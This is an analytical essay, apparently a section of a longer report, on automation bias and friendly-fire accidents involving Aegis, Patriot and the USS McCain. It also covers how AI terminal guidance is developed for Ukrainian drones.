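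Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited. When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending by 1,000 feet per mile. Rogers fired when it was about nine miles away. The petty officer thought it had earlier reached 11,000 feet, so by his reports it should have been at 5,000 to 8,000 feet. In fact it was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

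Investigators know this because Aegis had recorded the aircraft's path and every button the operators pressed. Without the tapes, the crew's version might well have been accepted. Four crew members believed the aircraft had been descending, and the ship reported the same to headquarters. Crowe told reporters that the plane had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these statements with the inquiry's findings, which contradicted all of them.

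### The official explanation and its critics

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, asked a Navy medical team how trained people could have misread a working display. The team attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, so he perceived the aircraft as diving.

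Nobody corrected him. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. Rogers had moved this officer, his best, out of the normal air-defence post for the Gulf deployment, and the inexperienced man who replaced him there did not provide a second check.

Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft from a military airfield that ignored warnings and flew straight at a ship in battle would have looked hostile anyway. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. His radar showed it climbing steadily and he detected no signals typical of a fighter, so he judged it to be an airliner. Automation bias affected him even though he was not using Aegis. According to Cox, he kept his judgment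 to himself because he assumed that the system gave Rogers a better picture.

The title of Time's *blaming men not machines* summed up the leaked findings, but none of the men was officially punished. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist had censured one officer, but the defence secretary told him to withdraw the censure, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

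Other officers were harder on Rogers, and some captains who had been nearby thought he had caused his own trouble. He had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, after one of them fired a short burst at his helicopter, probably as a warning. The first public version of the report left out that his ship was in Iranian waters.

Another objection concerns track numbers. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while Sides called it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending, which would have been true of the American jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores this theory, and Cox presents it as fact. The theory explains the answer Rogers got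 better than it explains the petty officer's repeated reports of a descent, because Crist wrote that the petty officer's own console would have shown a steady climb. He may have misread the decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

The displays made all of these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. The smaller readouts gave the current height but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two during a battle.

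Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the main Aegis contractor, had foreseen this problem. He had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* that Jaffe wanted an indicator for the rate of change in altitude and screamed at his boss about it, but lost the argument. In 1988 Crowe, after visiting an Aegis mock-up, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The official review therefore paid more attention to design than its critics sometimes suggest, though its recommendation came more than ten years after Jaffe's.

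### Testing decisions under stress

After the shootdown the Navy paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe one of its main products. (They date the shootdown to 1986, two years early.)

In simulated missions, experienced officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later. People had blamed the Vincennes crew for the same errors, but these officers made them without being under fire. This is probably the best evidence that Rogers's crew was not unusually bad.

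The researchers also found that in 87 percent of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation, they did so by matching it to something they had seen before. Much less often, they built up an explanation from the evidence. The team designed a prototype to help with both kinds of reasoning. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, and a refined version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. The designers deliberately did not have the computer make the decision or filter the data heavily.

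Eight expert teams each went through two scenarios with the prototype and two without. With the prototype, they identified more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not towards the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data.

These results are useful but mostly concern recognising real threats. Holding fire when the aircraft is an airliner is a different skill, and the main support for an improvement there was the officers' own opinion that the evidence panel would help. The researchers also could not tell which of the displays had made the difference.

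The programme, which began with an overloaded crew, also produced training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced course that sailors could take on board. They explain that budget cuts, smaller crews and more time overseas had pushed the Navy towards training at sea. The teaching therefore had to fit around sailors who had less time.

Dietterich's AIhub essay recounts how Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) credits the Navy for its response. The Navy completely overhauled the training of Aegis crews and, in Scharre's account, adopted many of the habits of highly reliable organisations. Scharre thinks a force should have those habits before it operates an autonomous weapon. His account is plausible, but Aegis crews fought few air battles in the decades after 1988. Unlike a carrier's deck crew, an Aegis crew could train for years without learning whether its habits worked, or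 whether it would recognise an airliner during a battle.

### Touchscreens on the McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew steered from touchscreens and had no mechanical throttles to check by feel. About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

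According to Ding, the captain liked the backup mode because he had not understood some of the automatic functions during sea trials, the manuals were poor, and the backup mode was simpler. The backup mode also removed built-in safeguards. Sailors had their own workaround of disabling the touchscreen so that nobody moved the rudder by accident. In high reliability theory, such flexibility is usually considered a strength of experienced crews, but on the McCain the captain's workaround made an accident more likely.

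The crew was also undertrained and acutely tired, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy had at first blamed the crew, and it dismissed the ship's top officers.

The Navy then asked sailors across the surface fleet which controls they wanted, and they overwhelmingly chose mechanical ones. In August 2019 it announced that Northrop Grumman, which had built the system, would simplify the touchscreens and add physical throttles. Ding says there is no evidence that users will have a say in the redesign. This seems a little harsh, since sailors had asked for throttles. He is more convincing about the years before the collision. The Navy announced the original contract in 2008, and its efforts to modernise the system did not involve its own specialists in how people use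 machines.

### How Gettysburg shot down an American jet

In December 2024 the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts were fighting the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, was in charge of the carrier group's air defence. In the early hours of 22 December it fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

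A year later the Navy published a 152-page investigation with many of its conclusions redacted. Two systems should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly: IFF, and Link 16, a data network over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had just changed and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. People on Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the jets as unknown and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

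A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working would treat a contact's silence as strong evidence that it is not friendly, when the silence is no evidence either way. In an invented example, a contact is equally likely to be a returning jet or a missile, and working IFF gets an answer from 99 in 100 friendly jets. If the contact does not answer working IFF, the chance that it is friendly falls to about 1 percent. If the IFF is dead, no answer can arrive and the chance stays at 50 percent. The investigators found that a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working contributed to the shootdown.

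TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. One official complained that the group had practiced together for two days, so it had to move on to the next item on the list when something did not work.

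The carrier group's military lawyer was the first on its staff to give a warning, after noticing friendly symbols on a contact that the crew had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, too little cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the captain's understanding of the situation strongly enough. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to judge how much risk had built up in the group. The IFF trouble was not confined to Gettysburg; a Navy officer told reporters it was "across the board". By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million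 correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

### What the Navy had kept since 1988

The Navy had become much stricter with captains. Fogarty found that Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, "acted in a prudent manner". The 2025 investigators called the decision to fire from Gettysburg "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy had relieved its captain little more than a month after the incident. The Navy may have raised its standards, or it may judge attacks on its own jets more severely than attacks on foreign airliners.

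The Navy also got better at looking for causes beyond the captain's actions. Within a year of the Gettysburg shootdown, it had paid for software repairs, and a fleet commander had criticised his own judgement in writing. But the jet crews saw nobody held responsible and nothing done to prevent another shootdown, so they shared their accounts with squadron mates, and somebody posted them online.

The lessons that depended on practice had not lasted. Fogarty had recommended a stronger air-defence post so that someone would confirm a vital report before the captain acted on it, but Gettysburg's captain did not get that help from his team. Vincennes had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. Gettysburg went into battle as the air-defence commander of a group its crew hardly knew. Crew turnover had weakened skills on aircraft carriers in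 much the same way when Rochlin and colleagues studied them in the 1980s.

The 1988 lesson that a crew should trust its console over its fears might even have done harm in 2024. Aegis had correct data about the airliner that Vincennes shot down, but Gettysburg's crew needed to doubt their displays. As with the Stark and Vincennes, a crew that had learned only the previous incident's lesson would have been prepared for the wrong mistake. A more useful rule for both Vincennes and Gettysburg would have been to find out where a contact's label came from before firing.

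The comparison is a little unfair to the modern Navy. Vincennes had never been in combat before the day it shot down the airliner, while more than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. Aegis crews may make fewer mistakes per battle than they did in 1988, but nobody can work out the rate because there is no count of the times a crew correctly held its fire.

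### Ding's theory of how accidents begin

Ding thinks these inquiries start too late. Fogarty's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times, by Ding's count, but never mentions RCA. Ding suggests that such gaps occur because military officers usually staff the inquiries and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment.

His alternative, software development lifecycle theory, begins with the waterfall model. In this model, officials write down what the software must do, a contractor designs and builds it, and the people who will use it see it only in the final tests, when changes are expensive. RCA developed Aegis under a military standard that followed this model. Jaffe recalled that the company sent its requirements to the Navy, which responded with a single meeting of a few hours.

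Ding identifies three ways this causes accidents. Designers produce confusing controls because they do not know how people will work under pressure. They also miss hazards that an experienced operator could have pointed out. When testers discover a fault, it is often too late and too costly to fix, so the force trains its people to cope with it. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety came at the concept stage.

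| | Ding's theory | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose choices matter most** | Contractors and senior procurement officials | The force that operates the system | The force that operates the system |
| **When** | At the contract and requirements stage, often a decade or more earlier | After the system enters service, above all in training | In the system's design and its later operation |
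| **How software fails** | Developers leave out what users know | Operators lack the training to manage it | It makes the system more complex and tightly coupled |
| **What sets off the accident** | A predictable fault that nobody fixed | A mistake that operators fail to contain | Parts interact in a way nobody expected |

He tests the theory on Vincennes, the McCain, the Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and one success, the Kabul airlift of August 2021. The US Air Force flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which builds programs in short cycles and tests them with users. When the surge in flights made the program falter, the team worked out fixes with the people using it and installed them within 12 hours. Kessel Run's former head argued that this would have been impossible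 with a program that users first saw at a single big release.

The McCain fits the theory best, because the Navy could have learned what was wrong with the touchscreens by asking the people who used them. There is also good evidence that the Vincennes fits. Jaffe's story is one man's memory of an argument in which later events proved him right, but Crowe recommended nearly the same indicator, and the TADMUS teams made the errors it was meant to prevent. Ding also cites congressional auditors who had been examining Aegis before the shootdown. They found that crews in its tests could guess the timing and direction of attacks.

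Ding's choice of cases is a problem, though, because like the investigators Perrow criticised, he does not check systems that had the same history and ran safely. He says himself that most military software has followed the waterfall model, so investigators would find a waterfall history behind almost any accident, and also behind many systems that never had an accident. Kabul is only one mission, as he admits, and the software there scheduled aircraft. The worst likely failure was that a plane would have no tanker to refuel it and would have to land in a country that would not take its passengers.

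Better software design would not have kept Rogers out of Iranian waters or made the captain of Sides speak up. Gettysburg, which is not among Ding's cases, fits all three theories about equally well because the fleet had faulty software, the crew lacked practice with the group, and several failures coincided with a helicopter landing. Ding accepts that such causes overlap, and that bad procurement can produce the complex systems that Perrow feared or defeat a crew's best habits.

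So the theory complements the older two by adding a cause that both neglect. It also suggests a cheaper remedy, since adding an altitude arrow to a design costs far less than training every later crew to manage without one.

### Software that changes while crews are using it

Ding wants militaries to build AI systems as Kessel Run builds its programs, with users involved from the start and frequent updates. Some Pentagon project managers object that the waterfall model's strict requirements keep software safe. He thinks the cases refute this, though he makes an exception for systems such as nuclear command, where releasing software without fixed requirements may be too risky. He also doubts that the Pentagon has changed as much as it claims, because its main contractors profit from old methods and many senior officials began their careers with them.

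Aegis is already moving towards continuous updates. If the Navy had been able to update it this way in the 1970s, Jaffe's indicator might have arrived within months of the first complaint from a ship. But an update changes a system that the crew has learned to use. Gettysburg's new watch did not know that one function had stopped working. If identification software changed every few weeks, the crew would have to keep track of how it now behaved, including in situations that the engineers never meant to affect. This is harder with an AI model, because the engineers may not be able to say in advance which of its judgements have changed. Any mistake in an update would also reach every ship that installed it.

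Software that reports its own condition could help. Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor themselves, and the people around them, for anomalies. On Gettysburg, a warning that IFF was down, and that a missing reply was therefore not evidence of a hostile aircraft, might have helped more than a better classifier.

He also argues that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot catch its errors. His example is face recognition by police in South Wales, which produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Staff at a desk can check each alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect cannot. Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision, so his position was much closer to the officer's.

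Quick updates based on user feedback can fix only the errors that users encounter. The planners in Kabul used their software constantly and noticed at once when it failed. An Aegis crew would soon report a slow or cluttered screen, but it might serve for years without meeting an airliner that looked like an attacker. To find errors that appear only in such rare cases, developers need recordings and simulators, with real crews at the consoles as in the TADMUS trials. Vincennes recorded the whole flight of Iran Air 655, and a new version of any identification software should at least recognise that flight as an airliner before a ship relies on it.

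## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

By the time it invaded Iraq in March 2003, the US Army had years of test results showing that the software in its Patriot air-defence system sometimes mistook one kind of aircraft or missile for another. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the developers never fully corrected this problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

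### How a battery labels what it sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two soldiers run the battle. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer checks its position, speed, flight path and electronic emissions, and whether it answers an IFF query. It then compares the results with stored descriptions of known threats. An object that descends steeply towards the radar and gives no IFF reply may match the description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. If it does, the crew see the symbol for such a missile on their screen.

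In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats but fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the crew can still abort a missile in flight. The crew rely on the computer's label in both modes.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that they had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been hostile, and one missed warhead could have destroyed a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

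That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with Patriot's performance, though scientists later disputed how well it had worked. The Army then cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), official guidance made automatic mode the default by 2002.

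The new default suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never launched. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. American Patriots engaged only 11 targets in all, and two of them were friendly aircraft. They made only one such mistake per 20,500 sorties, but these mistakes were 18 percent of their engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate per flight can produce a large share of wrong shots.

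### The Tornado, 23 March

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and launched. The two men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

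The RAF's inquiry found eight contributory factors, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

| Fault | How it contributed |
|---|---|
| Missile criteria | The computer's description covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| The Tornado's IFF | The encrypted mode had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning |
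| The battery's IFF | The battery had no codes loaded for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery |
| Rules of engagement | They let the crew fire in self-defence at an aircraft the computer had misclassified |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and practised on generic threats instead of false alarms |
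| Flight routes | Planners did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Several of these safeguards could each have saved the aircraft. A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the computer from mislabeling it. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But some of the faults were connected. The missing communications equipment kept the Patriot crew from seeing the wider picture of friendly flights and, according to the inquiry, may also explain why they had no unencrypted codes. This is the kind of hidden common cause that Sagan warned about in nuclear safety. The Tornado's crew could not use the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF because they did not know theirs was broken.

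US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, put more of the blame on the British aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the battery had followed its rules. The British explanation is more useful, because IFF failures were not rare. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe as early as the early 1990s.

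The RAF inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two may have started counting at different moments. The difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to radio the next battery, but ten seconds would not have been.

The crew also had little reason to trust the computer's "anti-radiation missile" label. Of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, nine were against real ballistic missiles, and another shot down the F/A-18 as a supposed ballistic missile. The Tornado was therefore the only target that American Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile. Their good record against ballistic missiles was not evidence of how well the computer recognised anti-radiation missiles.

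### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but left the computers in automatic mode.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes CENTCOM's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it believed was a missile heading towards it. Each report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile.

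The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only meant for the batteries to prepare. But the computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

CENTCOM's summary describes a simpler mistake, in which operators took White's jet for a missile and the command centre ordered two launches. It does not explain how a jet could look like a much faster missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference, rather than the jet, created a false missile track on the radars. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, then searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's jet. Hawley's account is probably the better one, because it explains more of what happened and his team had read the inquiry files. If he is right, the agreement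 between the batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than the operators thought, because the same interference could have created false tracks on both radars.

The standby rule was a poor safeguard. Under it, a routine order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, and the rule relied on an officer remembering that in the middle of a battle. But the rule did not cause this shootdown, since without it a battery in automatic mode would probably have fired at the false track even sooner.

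The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and CENTCOM eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post he did not hold the operators responsible.

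### Why watching a reliable machine is so hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked how crews could stay vigilant through a day of boredom that might end in "one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

Hawley concluded that the Army was asking operators to watch a computer and catch its mistakes, which people do very badly. An operator who handles every engagement himself has a rough idea of what is in the sky. Once a computer does this work, he mostly watches, and each day without trouble gives him more reason to trust it. If the computer makes a mistake, he has to work out what is going on, decide that the computer is wrong, and then stop it. He also has less practice at making such judgements, because the computer usually makes them.

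Better software can make this problem worse. The Army's roughly 40 batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the war. At that rate, a typical battery would shoot down one friendly aircraft in about 20 such wars, so its crew could not learn from experience alone what such a mistake looks like on the screen.

Training could have filled the gap, but crews mostly practised fixed routines. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. A crew that performed the drills well could qualify for duty without learning to question the system's label for a target. Hawley compares such crews to brittle software, because both work well until something unfamiliar happens. American policy required humans to keep "positive control" of automated weapons, but in his experience "a warm body" at the console often met the requirement.

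He blamed earlier decisions more than he blamed the crews. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without checking whether they could do it. Like Ding, he criticised the waterfall model of development.

Hawley has good grounds for saying the Army could have known. He had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. But Hawley's evidence comes from files, interviews and observation, and nobody has run a trial to test whether a better-trained crew, with the same broken IFF and missing radio equipment, would have spared the Tornado.

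Teaching crews to distrust the computer in general would also be a mistake. Trusting it was right in nine of the 11 engagements, and hesitating over a real ballistic missile could have killed many soldiers. Hawley accepts this and supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack. He wants crews who can tell when to trust the computer, which takes years of practice.

### What the Army changed

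The Army's centre for lessons learned circulated a briefing on the friendly-fire problems within months. Over the following years, the Army also changed the equipment. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. The Army also tried a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, because two people in a van were no longer enough.

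Whether Weapon Safe would have saved the Tornado depends on which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. If the Tornado shootdown was one of those, the battery's crew had already given the consent Weapon Safe now requires.

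Training improved less. After about a year of preparation, a unit tested new software meant to correct the failings of 2003. Hawley reports that attacks on friendly forces, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Hawley's team also worked with the air-defence school on a course in which experts coached crews through difficult cases. The course had good results, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

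By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of firing decisions, and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003. Crews also learned to check the computer's labels. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the old mistakes when events did not follow the script. Much of this was a failure to learn in the first place, since the Army had never fully restored the training and experience it cut after 1991.

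The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance gives a more favourable account, saying that air-defence soldiers know the Tornado case well and still carry its lessons forward nearly 20 years later. That may be true, but soldiers who know the case can still lack practice at recognising a false alarm. Test results would be better evidence, and the ones Hawley describes are discouraging.

### Was it the Army or the machine?

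The Navy's Aegis offers a range of modes similar to Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used this technology in very different ways, which biased Patriot crews towards the machine and Aegis crews towards human judgement. The Army made automatic mode the default and taught crews to trust it, while the Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each contact and warned them that equipment could fail.

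This explanation of the kinds of mistake each service made is persuasive. The Patriot crews believed a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misread a correct display. Kahn and colleagues go too far when they say that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, since Aegis could not tell aircraft types apart. The explanation is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because both ended in disaster.

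The comparison is also limited because it covers only two systems and a handful of incidents, 15 years apart and in different wars. The missions differed too, since Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles that gave crews very little time. That was one reason the Army chose automatic mode. The mission and the technology therefore helped shape the organisation, so the effects of all three are hard to separate.

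The Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 complicates the argument further, because a Navy crew mistook a friendly jet for a missile, much as the Patriot crews had, despite its training in human judgement. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that may help explain this. It warns that IFF may be faulty, but says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Both services treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility, even though their IFF equipment often failed.

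A better test would compare Patriot units that had the same equipment and mission but different rules. The closest case came after the Tornado shootdown, when commanders changed the procedure but kept the automatic mode. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. An organisation can use a machine more carefully, but here the machine gave operators so few ways to intervene that the new procedure failed.

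### Kuwait, March 2026

In early March 2026, during a war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. The shootdowns happened shortly after 7 a.m. local time, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected and survived, as Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*.

CENTCOM first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. According to press accounts of a preliminary inquiry, however, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible. No final report seems to be public, so the cause remains uncertain. If a battery fired, investigators will need to establish what its computer displayed and which mode it was in. If a pilot fired, the pilot made the same basic mistake as the Patriot crews, but without an automated system choosing the target.

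In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery, but nobody was hurt. Coyle said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. People under attack can misidentify friendly forces even without automation, so removing the Patriot's automatic mode would not eliminate the risk of friendly fire.

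Inquiries can also take longer than the fighting. CENTCOM published its findings on the Tornado after 14 months and on the F/A-18 after 20. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that one of the pilots from the Kuwait shootdown was flying over Iran about a month after he ejected when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet. For pilots who return to combat that quickly, the most useful findings are those investigators can share within days, such as whether the jets' IFF was working and whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets were coming.

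## AI-guided drones in Ukraine: learning from frequent small failures

Ukrainian drone pilots see failures every day, whereas American Patriot crews had few mistakes of their own to learn from in 2003. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, mostly small first-person-view (FPV) drones that a pilot flies into a target while watching live video. Most FPV attacks fail, but each failure loses only a cheap drone, and the pilot can launch another. Like carrier deck crews, drone units seem to have the advantage of constant practice and quick feedback.

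The best account of how they use it is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote it after dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

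Jamming is the main reason for putting AI in these drones. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut a drone's link to its pilot within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can block the signal too. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over this last stretch, after the link is lost.

In the version made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot spots a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone. The Kyiv Independent compares the lock to focus tracking on a digital camera. Because the pilot chooses the target from outside the jammed zone, the drone can complete the attack without him. The module costs $50 to $100.

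A simple tracker follows the part of the picture the pilot marked, without identifying what it shows, and can lose it behind smoke or against a similar background. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles on rough ground.

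More advanced software recognises targets by comparing the camera's image with examples it has learned. It can miss a camouflaged tank or mistake an inflatable decoy for a real one. CSIS reports that such software can detect deceptions that fool the human eye. But Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys regularly fool Russian drone operators, and that algorithms are even easier to fool. Both could be right, since a model may learn to recognise a familiar decoy and still mistake a new one for a real target.

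### From the front line to the developer

Some manufacturers collect reports directly from pilots. ZIR System, which makes a target-recognition kit, asks new pilots what they find difficult. Skydio, an American company, sent teams to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 after Russian jamming defeated its older drone. It had built that drone to US military requirements written for conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rarely a problem. Skydio's next model can resist jamming.

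Ukraine's defence ministry keeps much of the data. Several people can watch the same live video from a reconnaissance drone and log what they see, such as tank positions and destroyed vehicles, on a shared digital map. A ministry team called Avengers labels footage to a common standard that covers details such as the season and the picture's resolution. Approved companies can train their software on the footage that suits them inside the ministry's secure system. The team also keeps separate test pictures, in which a tank might be hidden in bushes or covered by an anti-drone net, to identify models that have only memorised their training pictures.

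The clearest figure for speed comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to gather enough recordings, then updates every station remotely. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new drone model takes longer, between several weeks and a month, because engineers have to adjust it by hand. Updating the software on a drone that already carries the kit should be quicker. Even a month is short compared with the decade or more between Jaffe's request for an altitude indicator on Aegis and Admiral Crowe's similar recommendation.

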